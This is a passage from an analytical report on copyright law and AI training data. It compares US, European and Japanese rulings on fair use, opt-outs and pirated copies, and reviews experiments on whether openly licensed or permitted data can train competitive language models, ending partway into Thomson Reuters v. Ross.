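He thought the third argument could often win. Readers will still buy Agatha Christie, but a flood of machine-written mysteries might keep the next Agatha Christie from being noticed. He expected little harm to memoirs, which people read because of who wrote them, and more to news reports, gardening guides, and typical romance and spy novels.

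The plaintiffs hardly mentioned dilution. It wasn't in their complaint, and all they offered later was part of an expert's report citing articles about machine-written books on Amazon. Chhabria wanted to know whether Llama could write such books, whether they competed with these plaintiffs' books, how many sales the plaintiffs lost to them, and how much of the damage came from training on copyrighted books. Meta's expert found no noticeable effect on sales shortly after the release of Llama 3, and on that record Meta was bound to win.

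The outcome could easily have been different. *From Input to Impact* (Winters and Mechling, 2025) notes that, by the judge's account, any "meaningful evidence on market dilution" would have allowed the authors' case to continue. Publishers Weekly quotes his prediction that plaintiffs "will often win" when they have better evidence of market effects.

A model trained only on permitted books could also displace authors, and Chhabria allowed for this in his last question to the plaintiffs. His baseline was a world in which developers train language models without copyrighted books, not a world without language models, so only the extra harm from using those books counts. This is a fairer measure of what the developer owes to the authors it copied, but it is very hard to calculate because it requires an estimate of the sales they would have lost to a model that was never built.

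The market dilution theory also makes the law less predictable. Under Chhabria's approach, whether the copying was lawful may depend on what readers buy years later, and the answer may differ between a gardening guide and a memoir in the same dataset. This may be a sensible way to protect authors, but a developer can't look up a book's legal status if it depends on future sales.

### Where the judges disagree

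Chhabria criticized his colleague Alsup by name. Alsup had compared the flood of competing works to what might happen if schools taught children to write well, and had said that copyright doesn't protect authors from that kind of competition. Chhabria called the analogy "inapt" because one person with a language model can produce countless books with very little time or effort. Alsup had assumed that these works would appear and held that they made no legal difference, so better evidence would not have helped the authors in his court.

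The judges also disagree about pirated copies. Alsup treated Anthropic's pirated library as a separate use from training. Chhabria thought a judge should assess a download by its ultimate purpose, and that calling it piracy "begs the question", since the court has to decide whether the copying was unlawful. He thought the pirate source would matter mainly if Meta's downloads had helped the pirates, for instance by earning them advertising money, and the plaintiffs had no evidence of this. The disagreement is partly explained by the facts, because Anthropic kept books it never meant to train on, while Meta's downloads all seem to have been for training. But Alsup also had doubts about developers who delete the pirated files immediately.

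The U.S. Copyright Office had already taken positions on these questions in a pre-publication report in May 2025. EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* reports that the Office concluded some training will be fair use and some won't, depending on how the developer got the material, what the model does and how it affects the market. The Office expected non-commercial research to have a strong fair-use claim. It expected a company to have a weak one if it copied expressive works from pirate sites to produce competing works when licences were reasonably available.

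| Question | Alsup | Chhabria | U.S. Copyright Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does competition from new machine-written works count against the developer? | No | Yes, with evidence, and it may decide the case | Yes |
| Do lost fees for training licences count? | No | No | Yes, where a licensing market exists or is likely to develop |
| What follows if the copy was pirated? | Keeping it in a permanent library infringes | The court judges the download by its purpose | It weighs against fair use but doesn't decide the matter |
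| Is training like a person reading? | Yes, in the ways that matter | No | No |

The Office's report doesn't bind any court, but it matters because the agency that administers US copyright law endorsed market dilution six weeks before Chhabria did and rejected the one point about market harm on which both judges later agreed. After reading the report and both rulings, a developer's lawyer could advise with some confidence against keeping a pirated library, but could give little other advice with the same confidence.

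Bruni traces this deep disagreement to a conflict between the first and fourth fair use factors. In earlier cases, a transformative copy usually served a different market from the original, as a search engine for books does, so the two factors tended to favor the same side. A language model can be transformative and still compete with the books it was trained on. Judges then have to decide which factor matters more, and the statute doesn't specify.

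### Germany, Britain, the EU and Japan

Courts in Europe have disagreed on the more basic question of whether a model contains copies of the works it was trained on. GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known songs, which ChatGPT reproduced in response to simple prompts. In November 2025 the Munich Regional Court held that the model had memorized the lyrics and that this was itself a form of reproduction. It accepted that the EU's text and data mining exception can cover the copying needed to prepare and analyse a dataset, but held that it does not cover lasting copies inside the model. The judgment was open to appeal.

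A week earlier, the High Court in London had reached the opposite conclusion about Stable Diffusion. Getty Images had accused its developer, Stability AI, of training on millions of its photographs, but dropped that part of the case during the trial because it couldn't show that the training had taken place in Britain. It still claimed that the model itself was an "infringing copy" imported into the country. The judge rejected this claim because the model's weights didn't store or reproduce the photographs. Getty won only a narrow point about trademarks, because some generated pictures showed its watermark.

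The two rulings don't flatly contradict each other. The German judges had lyrics that the model reproduced almost word for word, while the British judge was considering a model that, on the evidence before her, stored no pictures. Still, a developer with one model and customers in both countries has to plan for both answers. The British judge later gave Getty permission to appeal on whether a model can be an infringing copy.

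Britain has no general exception for commercial text and data mining. In December 2024 the government proposed one with an opt-out, much like the EU's, and called this its preferred option. Musicians, writers and film-makers objected strongly, and in March 2026 the government said it no longer had a preferred option. British law on training has therefore not changed, and Getty's experience suggests that a developer can avoid much of it by training elsewhere.

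The EU's rule looks clearer because a statute sets out its conditions. A commercial developer must have lawful access to the works, respect opt-outs, and keep its copies only as long as the mining requires. Universities and similar bodies have a separate exception for scientific research that owners can't opt out of. The EU has also tried to stop companies from avoiding opt-outs by training abroad. Its AI Act requires developers that offer general-purpose models in the EU to have a policy for respecting opt-outs, and according to the Act's preamble, this applies wherever the training takes place.

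A photographer in Hamburg sued LAION, the non-profit that made the dataset of captioned pictures, for downloading one of his images from an agency's website whose terms prohibited automated copying. In December 2025 the Hamburg appeals court ruled for LAION, finding that terms in ordinary language were not machine-readable by the standards of 2021, when LAION made the copy. Software that can interpret ordinary language is now common, so the same terms might count as a valid opt-out today. The EU's top court has not yet settled such questions, and its first generative AI case may not do so, since Szpunar considered the training issues in it hypothetical.

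Japan is more permissive. Under Article 30-4 of its Copyright Act, in force since 2019, anyone may use a work for data analysis, including commercially, as long as the purpose isn't to enjoy the thoughts or feelings that the work expresses. Owners can't opt out. The exception doesn't apply if the use would "unreasonably prejudice" the owner's interests. Japan's Agency for Cultural Affairs tried to explain this limit in guidance published in 2024, which doesn't bind the courts. It suggested that a developer might exceed the limit by getting around a technical block to copy a database that its owner sells for analysis. A developer may also lose the exception by training a model to reproduce the expression in particular works.

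### Questions still before the courts

In September 2026, a US appeals court ruled on AI training for the first time, rejecting a fair use defence but stressing that the product, a legal research tool, was not generative AI (Law360, *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*). The main questions about language models were still open. By November 5, US courts had not settled whether AI companies may train on copyrighted work (Williams, 2026, *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training*).

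Several pending cases could help settle the law. The New York judge hearing the suits against OpenAI has to decide how to treat market dilution, with more evidence than Chhabria had. Some authors and publishers left the Anthropic settlement and are suing separately, and music publishers want $3 billion from the company over more than 20,000 songs and other works. Chhabria also left one claim against Meta undecided. Meta downloaded books through a file-sharing network in which users' computers can pass on pieces of a file while they receive it. The authors say Meta therefore also distributed pirated books, which may not be fair use even if training is.

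Appeals courts will have to decide whether Alsup or Chhabria is right about dilution, whether a pirated copy used only for training can be fair use, and whether lost licence fees count. If they disagree, the Supreme Court may have to settle these questions. This could take years, and developers will have trained many more models by then.

### One novel, four copies

Suppose that four companies each train a commercial language model on the same new novel. One downloads it from LibGen. Another buys a used paperback for $5, scans it and destroys the paper. A third pays the novelist for a licence. The fourth copies the text from her website, where she has posted the whole novel along with a machine-readable opt-out. None of the finished models can recite the book. If each company does all its copying and training in one place, the likely status of its copy is as follows:

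| Source of the copy | United States | European Union | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pirate site | Infringing, on Alsup's view, if the company keeps it in a permanent library. Possibly fair, on Chhabria's view, if it is for training | Infringing, because the company had no lawful access | Probably lawful for training, though the government discourages it |
| Used paperback, scanned | The scan is probably fair use. Training on it is too, unless she can prove serious harm to her market | Probably lawful, unless the owner has reserved the right | Lawful |
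| Licence | Lawful within its terms | Lawful within its terms | Lawful within its terms, though the company probably didn't need a licence |
| Her website, despite the opt-out | Fair use decides, since the law has no opt-out rule for training | Infringing | Usually lawful |

Only the licensed copy is safe everywhere. The scanned paperback is the next safest, but it carries a legal risk in Europe. For works that aren't online, EU law lets owners reserve their rights by means other than machine-readable code, so a sentence on the copyright page forbidding AI training may well have legal force there, though it does little in the United States.

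The fourth company could also be liable in the United States if it broke through a technical barrier to reach the text, which a separate law forbids. *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* (Mills, 2026) reports that Canadian news publishers brought such a claim against Anthropic in October 2026. An opt-out signal that doesn't block crawlers may not count as a barrier.

### What the legal differences have to do with right and wrong

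All four models learn the same thing from the novel. If the legal differences between them are also moral differences, that must be because of how each company treated the novelist or other people.

The licensed copy is the easiest to defend because the author agreed to its use and the company paid her. Meta's experience suggests that for ordinary trade books a company would often have to deal with the author rather than a publisher. In those cases, the legal difference matches a difference in whether the author consented and was paid.

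The opt-out matches consent less well. EU law protects a novelist who opts out in the right format, but not one who has never heard of opt-outs or whose publisher forgot to add the code. The website hosting the Hamburg photographer's picture prohibited automated copying in plain words that any visitor would have understood. The court may have read the statute correctly, but a company that understands a refusal and ignores it because of its format has still disregarded someone's wishes.

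The difference between the pirated copy and the used paperback is harder to explain, because the novelist earns nothing from either. Anthropic made this point in its defence, arguing that it could have bought used copies "without having to pay Authors at all". Alsup replied that Anthropic had instead taken the books from pirates. That is a good legal answer, since the company had no right to the copies it kept, but it doesn't explain what the novelist would have gained if the company had spent $5 at a second-hand shop.

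A novelist might gain a little when a developer buys a used copy of her book, though at most a few cents. People pay more for new books if they can resell them, and a developer that buys up used copies may push some readers towards new ones. A better argument for distinguishing buying from piracy is that if a good purpose entitled everyone to free copies, students would stop buying textbooks and nobody could afford to write them. Buying used copies does no such damage, because somebody had to buy each one new first and only one person at a time can own it. So the law does track something morally important, the survival of a market that authors depend on. But this protects authors in general, and it gives a novelist who objects to training no reason to feel better about the company that bought her book used.

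Buying a used copy also doesn't show that the company wronged the author by not paying her. Readers who buy second-hand books don't pay the author either, and hardly anyone thinks they do wrong. If the company did wrong, it was by training on the book, and the law's distinction between pirated and purchased copies doesn't address that complaint. Under the Anthropic settlement, a pirated book cost the company about $3,000, 600 times the price of the $5 paperback, though a model can learn equally well from either.

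The rule also favours companies with money. Bruni quotes Lee's objection that if developers must buy and scan every book, large companies gain an advantage over small startups and university researchers. A graduate student who downloads ten thousand pirated novels to study how dialogue has changed may be a worse offender under the law than a company that buys the same novels and trains a commercial chatbot on them. Chhabria's approach handles this better because he gives weight to whether a use is commercial and whether it harms sales, and the student's study is unlikely to reduce any novelist's sales.

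The differences between countries have the least to do with how anyone treated the novelist. A company that copies the novel from her website despite her opt-out probably breaks the law in Munich but probably not in Tokyo, even though her wishes and the effect on her sales are the same in both cases.

A supporter of the legal test could compare copyright rules to traffic rules. People drive on the left in Japan and on the right in Germany. Neither side is morally better, but once a country has chosen, drivers who ignore the choice endanger others. Similarly, each country may strike its own balance between authors and developers, and everyone there should respect it. The comparison works for companies and authors who live under the same rules and can vote to change them. It works less well when the company can move its computers to another country. A driver in Munich has to follow German traffic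 rules, but a developer can train in Japan on a novel by a German author, who had no say in Japanese law.

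## How much useful training data is uncopyrightable or unlicensed

The total amount of uncopyrightable or unlicensed training data doesn't show how much of it developers may use, because the two categories are legal opposites. Nobody owns the boiling point of ethanol, so a developer can use it without asking anyone. A blog post copied without permission has an owner who hasn't agreed to its use. One practical objection to judging training data by legal status overlooks this difference. It holds that most of the useful data is uncopyrightable or unlicensed, so the test would either apply to almost nothing or rule out nearly everything.

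### Three readings of the claim

Most useful text is copyrightable, because ordinary web pages have copyright owners and models learn most facts from sentences that someone wrote. If most useful training data were uncopyrightable, nearly every dataset would pass a legal test, and people who object to secrecy or lost jobs would need grounds other than copyright.

Most of the data developers use appears to be unlicensed. Loakman and Lin write that most large-scale training still relies on mass-collected text, with little regard for licences. *The Common Pile v0.1* searched 52 snapshots of Common Crawl for openly licensed pages and kept about 15 billion tokens after checking and cleaning. Stoltz and colleagues estimate that the whole archive probably contains more than 100 trillion tokens. The figures aren't fully comparable, because the archive contains many duplicates and the search was strict,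 but open licences clearly cover only a very small share of the web.

If the data is unlicensed, legal status matters a great deal, because almost the whole dataset depends on an exception such as fair use. A ruling against developers would be expensive for them, which is a reason to think hard about the rule. But a legal-status test isn't wrong just because many datasets would fail it.

Some people mean instead that developers couldn't get permission even if they tried. Common Crawl alone adds three to five billion pages a month. *The German Commons* (Gienapp, Schlatt and colleagues, 2025) calls consent from authors or copyright holders "infeasible at web scale". *The Common Pile v0.1* cites an estimate that paying the writers of a training dataset even low wages would cost billions of dollars.

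If so, a rule that required permission for every item would forbid training on most of the web. This is a good reason to consider other rules, such as an opt-out or a payment set by law, but it doesn't make the data ownerless. Similarly, a company that wants to lay a cable under ten thousand gardens may find it impractical to bargain with every household. A sensible legislature might let it dig for a fixed fee, but until then the company needs each household's permission.

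Some owners are also much easier to reach than others. For an experiment described below, the National Library of Norway got consent from organizations that represent the country's rights-holders to train models on about 492,000 books and 47 million newspaper texts. Nobody could make a similar deal with millions of anonymous forum users. Permission is therefore most practical for books and newspapers, whose owners have brought many of the lawsuits. But such a deal requires an organization that represents the owners, and Meta found none for American trade books.

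### Five items of data

| Item | Owner under US copyright law | What a developer needs | What could complicate this |
|---|---|---|---|
| A table of melting points | Nobody owns the figures | Nothing | An original selection or layout may have an owner, and the EU has a separate right in databases |
| A forum answer under a share-alike licence | The person who wrote it | To follow the licence | A trained model might have to carry the same licence |
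| A blog post with no licence | The blogger | Permission, or an exception such as fair use | A court may reject the exception |
| A federal court opinion | Nobody | Nothing | It may quote a protected book, and a publisher may own the headnotes, or summaries, that it adds |
| A story that a model wrote from a one-line prompt | Nobody | Nothing in copyright law | It may repeat a protected passage, and a contract may restrict its use |

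Only the blog post is unlicensed. The forum answer is copyrighted but openly licensed, because its writer owns it and has given everyone permission in advance. The claim leaves out openly licensed work, which supplies much of the best permitted data.

The facts in the table are free to use, but a model also needs examples of how people write about facts. Van Oort, Brinkkemper and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-NL Public Corpus*, describe a dataset for a Dutch language model. They left out Wikipedia because of its share-alike licence and used Wikidata, a public database of facts that anyone may use without conditions. A program turned each entry into a Dutch sentence, for instance that Willem-Alexander has the title Prince of Orange. The sentences were repetitive, so another model paraphrased them. The paraphrases were more varied but still worse than human writing.

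The forum answer is hard to classify because its share-alike licence requires anyone who publishes an adaptation to use the same licence. If a trained model is an adaptation of its data, a company that trained on the answer might have to publish its model on those terms. No court has settled this, and van Oort and colleagues exclude share-alike text to be safe. The Common Pile includes it, and answers from the Stack Exchange forums made up 13 percent of the training text for the project's first model. The two projects treat the same answer differently even though nobody disputes who owns it or what its licence says.

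These licences also require developers to credit the writers, which is easy in a published dataset but much harder for a model's output. And a programmer who answered a question on Stack Exchange in 2012 agreed to let people reuse the answer, but may not have imagined it being used to train a language model. *The Common Pile v0.1* acknowledges this, and calls open licences only a first step toward ethical training data.

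### Who owns text that a model wrote

Copyright in the United States requires a human author. The U.S. Copyright Office concluded in January 2025 that writing a prompt doesn't by itself make someone the author of the output, because the system largely determines how to express the idea. People can still own what they contribute, such as their own sentences, a creative arrangement of the outputs or a substantial edit. In March 2025 a federal appeals court confirmed that a machine can't be an author, in a case about a picture that the computer scientist Stephen Thaler said his system had made on its own. The Supreme Court declined to hear his appeal in March 2026.

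A million exercises that a model wrote without human editing are uncopyrightable in the United States, but this doesn't remove other people's rights. If the model has memorized a page of a novel and repeats it in an exercise, the novelist still owns the copyright in that page.

A contract can restrict the use of text that nobody owns. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026) describes a Tamil language model whose developers let commercial models such as Claude and GPT plan the work and write the user's side of training conversations, but not the replies their own model would learn to give. An audit found two places where text from commercial models had got into the data anyway. The developers also used two tools for reading scanned pages that had terms about training on their output. One company forbids it without written permission, and the other tool's licence treats a model trained substantially on the output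 as a derivative of the tool.

Dataset makers disagree about how to handle model-written text. Van Oort and colleagues accept it if a model only translated or rephrased a traceable, permitted source, and reject it if the facts came from the model. The makers of the Common Pile avoid all text written by language models, because it is legally unclear whether anyone can put an open licence on the output of a model trained on unlicensed data. Their caution makes sense for someone who wants to respect creators as well as obey the law, because a model's output can have no owner even when the people whose work trained the model never agreed to that use.

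### False licence labels

A developer that wants only permitted text has to rely on licence labels, and many of them are wrong. Sometimes a person who doesn't own a work reposts it under an open licence, which *The Common Pile v0.1* calls "license laundering". For example, a fan might upload a novelist's audiobook to YouTube and mark it as free to reuse without the novelist's permission.

Other labels are accurate but cover less than they seem to. Several large web datasets, including Dolma and FineWeb, carry a licence that covers the collection but not the pages in it. A blogger whose post is in Dolma still owns the post and hasn't licensed it to anyone. This distinction is easy to miss. Loakman and Lin name Olmo, a model trained on Dolma, as an example of training on "ethically collected data". *ufakzeka-1* (2026), which describes a small Turkish model, lists web datasets with this kind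 of licence among sources that permit commercial use, which is true of the collections but not necessarily of the pages.

A label may also apply to only one part of a page. Van Oort and colleagues found that a program could find an open licence at the foot of a page and wrongly apply it to the text, when it covered only the icons. They therefore accepted a page only if the licence appeared in the header or footer and the rest of the site was consistent with it. They then checked further by hand.

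A dataset's licence label can change as people copy and translate it. *Agaram 2.5B* gives the example of a Tamil translation of Alpaca, a set of practice instructions from Stanford University. The translation's label allows commercial use, but Stanford released the original for non-commercial use only. A developer that reads only the translation's label would think it could use the data commercially, which the original licence forbids.

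Careful checking takes a lot of work and removes a lot of text. The Common Pile inspected the thousand largest websites in its search by hand, and chose more than 2,000 YouTube channels that publish their own speech. It rejected the ready-made collection YouTube Commons because the people who licensed the videos might not have owned them. But Gienapp and colleagues take 14.5 billion tokens from that collection, over 9 percent of their dataset, and van Oort and colleagues translate transcripts from it into Dutch. Gienapp and colleagues acknowledge that they trust their sources' license labels without independently auditing them. The advertised size of a "permitted" dataset therefore depends partly on how strictly its makers checked the licenses.

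The same uncertainty affects models built on other models. *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026) describes a model that draws conclusions from medical research. Its developer kept one version private because 1,226 of its training articles had restrictive licences or none, and trained the equivalent stage of the public version only on permissively licensed articles. But the public version started from a model trained on abstracts whose licences nobody had checked individually. That model was built on Qwen3, whose open licence covers the use of its weights but doesn't show that all its training data was openly licensed.

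### Is permitted data enough?

The best-known test of permitted data is the Common Pile, which EleutherAI's announcement says took two years to assemble. It contains about 8 terabytes of text from 30 sources, including research papers, patents, parliamentary debates, old books, forum answers and software. Its makers used it to train two models called Comma, each with 7 billion parameters, one on 1 trillion tokens and the other on 2 trillion. They compared both with models of the same size that other groups had trained on similar amounts of largely unlicensed text.

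The table shows part of the comparison. The exam questions come from MMLU, which covers many school and university subjects. In HellaSwag, a model chooses the most likely continuation of an everyday scene, and in HumanEval it writes short programs, with ten attempts at each. The last column gives the average score on these and eight other tests.

| Model | Training tokens | Exam questions | Everyday scenes | Programs | Average of 11 tests |
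|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Comma, shorter training** | 1 trillion | 42.4 | 62.6 | 36.5 | 54.7 |
| Llama 1 | 1 trillion | 34.8 | 76.2 | 19.9 | 53.4 |
| MPT | 1 trillion | 30.2 | 77.6 | 27.3 | 54.3 |
| OpenLLaMA | 1 trillion | 40.3 | 72.6 | 27.6 | 54.5 |
| **Comma, longer training** | 2 trillion | 49.8 | 64.4 | 44.2 | 57.4 |
| Llama 2 | 2 trillion | 45.8 | 76.2 | 26.1 | 55.8 |
| DeepSeek LLM | 2 trillion | 48.5 | 74.1 | 43.1 | 58.8 |
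| Qwen3 8B | 36 trillion | 77.0 | 77.0 | 94.5 | 71.3 |

The Comma models match their rivals overall, which shows that a developer can build a competent language model without unlicensed text. But their averages depend heavily on programming tests. Without the two programming tests, the first Comma model averages 58.9 against 59.9 for Llama 1, and the second averages 60.6 against 62.1 for Llama 2.

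Openly licensed datasets are weak on everyday life. A model learns what people do at a barbecue or in a gym partly from personal blogs, hobby sites and tutorials, and the Common Pile contains few of these. The owners of such pages have usually never thought about licences, so the claim that useful data is unlicensed is largely right for this kind of knowledge.

The amount of useful text is also much smaller than 8 terabytes. Cleaning and removing duplicates left 1.8 terabytes, or about 460 billion tokens. Patents were the largest source after this, but they made up only 4 percent of the training text because they improved the models less than other sources did. Research papers took up much less space but made up more than a quarter of the training text. To reach a trillion tokens, the developers had to train the first model on many of the best sources six times. They trained the second model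 on the same mixture twice, which they think was probably not the best use of it.

Qwen3, which came out shortly before the Common Pile, was trained on 36 trillion tokens, nearly eighty times as many as the Common Pile had after cleaning. It scored much higher than models trained on the Common Pile, so a fair comparison with models from 2023 can't establish whether permitted data could support the best models of 2026. The higher scores don't show that unlicensed text is better, because Qwen3 also had far more training.

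*Common Corpus* (Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset of about 2 trillion tokens, mostly in the public domain, and two small models trained on it that did about as well as others of their size. The Common Pile paper reports a controlled test in which identical models were trained on 28 billion tokens of each dataset. The Common Pile model averaged 40.8 and the Common Corpus model 37.6, while a model trained on FineWeb, an unlicensed web dataset, averaged 43.7. The tests were in English, which put Common Corpus at a disadvantage because it covers many languages, while the Common Pile is mainly English.

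For other languages, the main difficulty is that permitted text is old. The German Commons contains 154.56 billion tokens from 41 sources, with nearly half from newspaper archives, the largest of which runs from 1671 to 1994. Van Oort and colleagues found that the Dutch part of Common Corpus was mostly text about 140 years old. A model can learn grammar from such text, but not how to use modern technology.

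Asking for permission can partly fill this gap. Van Oort and colleagues gathered 36 billion Dutch tokens that were in no other training dataset, some of them from websites whose owners explicitly agreed. Their public collection also has about 207 billion tokens of English and 232 billion of code. The GPT-NL model also trains on a separate closed dataset that publishers and others licensed to the project. Some owners will allow a developer to train on their work but not to give it away, so requiring permission leaves more data available than requiring openness.

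Later projects have trained better models on the same kind of material. *Anchored Decoding* (2026) describes TinyComma, a 1.8-billion-parameter model trained on about 170 billion tokens of the Common Pile. It did better than other openly licensed models of its size, but worse than the larger Comma models and models trained on legally riskier text.

*MixtureVitae* (Nguyen, May and colleagues, 2025) reports a bigger improvement. It presents a dataset of 211 billion tokens and compares it with others by training identical models with up to 1.7 billion parameters on up to 300 billion tokens. The largest model trained on MixtureVitae clearly beat those trained on the Common Pile and Common Corpus, and roughly caught up with models trained on two popular web datasets. The best results still came from unlicensed web text. MixtureVitae also isn't purely permitted data, since it includes government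 websites with no explicit licence, which the paper justifies by fair use, and web pages found by searching for the names of licences. The paper accurately calls the dataset "risk-mitigated". The experiment shows that a developer can do well with much less unlicensed text, but not that a developer can do without it entirely.

### What copyrighted works add

In late 2023, Norwegian publishers asked for compensation if developers used their books and newspapers, and the government asked the National Library to find out how valuable these works were for training models. De la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues (2024) report the results in *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models*. They trained 17 models with 7 billion parameters each. They trained one on a base dataset of 40 billion words that left out the protected books and newspapers, and another, for the same number of steps,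 on an extended dataset of 82 billion words that included them. They also trained the base model further on particular kinds of protected text, and tested all the models on 28 Norwegian tasks.

| Protected text added | Change in average performance |
|---|---|
| All books and newspapers (trained from scratch) | +6.73% |
| Non-fiction books and newspapers | +6.52% |
| Newspapers | +6.37% |
| Non-fiction books | +3.22% |
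| Fiction | −1.40% |

Newspapers account for most of the benefit. The figures below the first row probably overstate the benefit of the added text a little, because the base model used for comparison did not get the extra training. Even with that training, adding fiction seems to have made the model slightly worse. But the tasks were mostly ones such as answering questions, translating and summarizing, and the researchers say they need better tests of creative writing. Fiction did make the model's own prose more varied. The results therefore don't show that novels are worthless to developers, especially those who want to sell a tool for writing novels.

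The benefit almost disappeared when the researchers started from Mistral 7B, which was already proficient in English. They suggest that a model already trained on a lot of text may gain little from more, whatever the legal status of the added text, or that Mistral's undisclosed training data may already have contained similar material. Only the first explanation suggests that developers can do without publishers' work.

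The experiment also showed that rights-holders can narrow the permission they gave once they learn what their work is worth. After seeing the results, some demanded that older agreements be reinterpreted, and the researchers had to remove about a billion words of newspaper text from the dataset they released. Models trained on the smaller dataset did about as well as those trained on the original.

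*Cloze Encounters* (Jia and Nagaraj, 2025) studied commercial models, whose training data the researchers couldn't control. They took 12,916 books, about half of which were in Books3, a pirated collection that has since been taken down. They selected up to 100 short passages from each book, hid a name in each passage, and asked the models to supply it. In a passage from *The Lightning Thief*, for instance, a model had to identify Grover as the character who pulls his feet up onto a branch.

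Models might be more accurate on books in Books3 simply because those books are more famous. To account for this, Jia and Nagaraj estimated the effect of inclusion from the differences in inclusion that publication year could explain, since Books3 contains unusually many books from certain years, particularly the early 2010s. They also adjusted for popularity. Being in Books3 raised accuracy by 23 percent for GPT-3.5 and 21 percent for GPT-4o. The increase was 7 to 9 percent for Claude 3 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, and there was no measurable effect for the 8-billion-parameter version. The effect was larger for less popular books, which other websites are less likely to quote or summarize.

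These percentages are relative improvements, so the absolute gains are smaller than they may sound. GPT-3.5 got only about 12 percent of the names right on average, so a 23 percent improvement means roughly three more correct answers in every hundred. The method also assumes that publication year affects accuracy only through a book's inclusion in Books3. People have had longer to discuss a book from 2013 online than one from 2022, which could inflate the estimates, and adjusting for the number of reviews may not fully correct for that. The estimate for Llama could instead be too low. Jia and Nagaraj could test only books that they found in LibGen, and Meta trained on LibGen, so Llama may have been trained on many of the comparison books as well. That would make Books3 seem less useful than it was.

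Sag makes a more basic objection in *Piracy, Proxies, and Performance*. He points out that other researchers had already used the same test to measure memorization, and argues that remembering a character's name doesn't show that a model is better at translating, summarizing or following instructions. This seems right. The study is good evidence that pirated books left a trace in commercial models, but it can't show how much worse the models would be without them.

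Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025), in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, tested what developers lose by respecting opt-outs. They took a dataset of educational web pages and removed every site that was blocking AI crawlers in January 2025, which reduced the number of tokens by 8 percent. They then trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens from the full and filtered datasets. The model trained on the filtered data averaged 42.8 on ten tests of general knowledge, which was not really different from the other model's 42.5. When they also removed 1,158 news publishers, whether or not those publishers had opted out, the average was 42.6.

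The loss was greater for specialized knowledge. The researchers took a model already trained on 1.6 trillion tokens and added medical sites that had opted out. Its score rose from 61.4 to 63.0 on questions about biomedical research and from 44.5 to 46.9 on another set of questions about health and science. A difference of about two points might matter more to a hospital than to a casual user.

Honouring opt-outs may have affected the model so little partly because opt-outs didn't work very well. A newspaper can block crawlers from its own website, but other sites republish its articles. In the original dataset, 0.35 percent of documents shared a long passage with pages from the *New York Times* website, and removing the sites that had opted out lowered that share only to 0.27 percent. The model could still learn much of the news from copies. This is bad for publishers, because it suggests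 that developers can honour their opt-outs with little loss and still use their reporting.

The study also doesn't show that permitted data is enough. Most of the remaining 92 percent of the text came from people who hadn't blocked a crawler, which isn't the same as giving a licence. *Apertus* (2025), which describes a Swiss open model, similarly applied current opt-outs to older web data. The model's makers call what remains "permissive content", but much of it is still unlicensed as this report uses the term.

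All these experiments used models that are small or old by the standards of late 2026, and their results suggest different effects as models grow. The Norwegian result suggests that protected text adds less to a model already trained on a lot of text. *Cloze Encounters* found that only the larger Llama model gained from pirated books, which suggests that bigger models retain more of each book. Neither result necessarily holds for the strongest current models. A convincing test would train two large models that differed only in whether their training data included protected works, then give both the same further training that commercial models get.

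### Model-written data, practice tasks and user logs

That further training matters because developers now use models to write new training data, in addition to collecting existing text. This makes the uncopyrightable share of a dataset much larger than it would have been in 2020. Model-written data is also a large part of why MixtureVitae did better than earlier permitted datasets. MixtureVitae includes a great deal of model-written instruction and reasoning material, and its biggest advantages were in mathematics and programming.

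Nguyen and colleagues generated this material using only permissively licensed models, starting from text that was permissively licensed or in the public domain. But a permissively licensed model may still have learned from unlicensed work, such as algebra textbooks. A legal test of the finished dataset alone would not detect this, which is why Fairly Trained also applies its rules to the model that writes the data.

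Practice tasks also reduce the need for found text. A developer gives a model a mathematics problem with a known answer, or asks it to write a program that must pass certain tests. The model makes many attempts, other software marks them, and training makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely. A computer can generate unlimited arithmetic problems, and copyright doesn't cover the answers. But people still write many of the harder problems, and a model needs training on text before it can attempt these tasks.

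Including practice problems for a test can also make a dataset look better than it is. MixtureVitae includes the practice problems that accompany GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, and Nguyen and colleagues then used GSM8K's test questions to measure the results. They checked the dataset for leaked test questions, but practice on similar problems may still explain part of MixtureVitae's lead over the Common Pile in mathematics. That part of the lead is little evidence of whether ordinary permitted prose can replace ordinary unlicensed prose.

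User logs are also useful because they show what people want from a model. Langlais and colleagues cite an analysis of a million ChatGPT conversations in which more than 30 percent of requests involved creative writing, such as stories, role-play or poems. Most training datasets contain little writing of this kind. The public domain has plenty of fiction, but a model trained only on it might use nineteenth-century language in a text message.

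A chatbot log that a company can call its own data may contain licensed, uncopyrightable and unlicensed text. Suppose a woman pastes a newspaper article into a chatbot and asks what it means for her pension. She owns her question if it is original enough, and the company can train on it if she accepted terms that allow this. In the United States nobody owns the model's reply. The newspaper still owns the article, which she had no right to license.

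Conversations like hers are also hard to replace. The Common Pile does include real conversations that anyone may use, from the public chat logs of Ubuntu, a free operating system. The logs go back to 2004 and contain about 1.3 billion tokens, but mostly from people trying to fix their computers.

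## Whether closed datasets give a lasting advantage

The legal research start-up Ross Intelligence wanted lawyers to be able to ask a question in plain English and get back the passages that answered it. It had about ten million court opinions, all free of copyright, but the opinions alone couldn't teach a program which passages answer which questions. For that, Ross needed examples of questions matched with answers, and the best ones belonged to a company it wanted to compete with.

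Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a research service for lawyers. Westlaw's editors write headnotes, which are short summaries of one point of law from an opinion, each linked to the passage it comes from. Any subscriber can read them, but Thomson Reuters decides who may train on them, so they are closed as training data. On September 29, 2026, a US appeals court ruled in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross* that Ross's use of them was not fair use.

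### How Ross got the headnotes

Thomson Reuters refused Ross a licence, apparently to prevent this kind of use. According to Stevens & Lee's *Third Circuit Poised to Decide Whether Training an AI Model on Copyrighted*, Ross got around the refusal by using another company, LegalEase.

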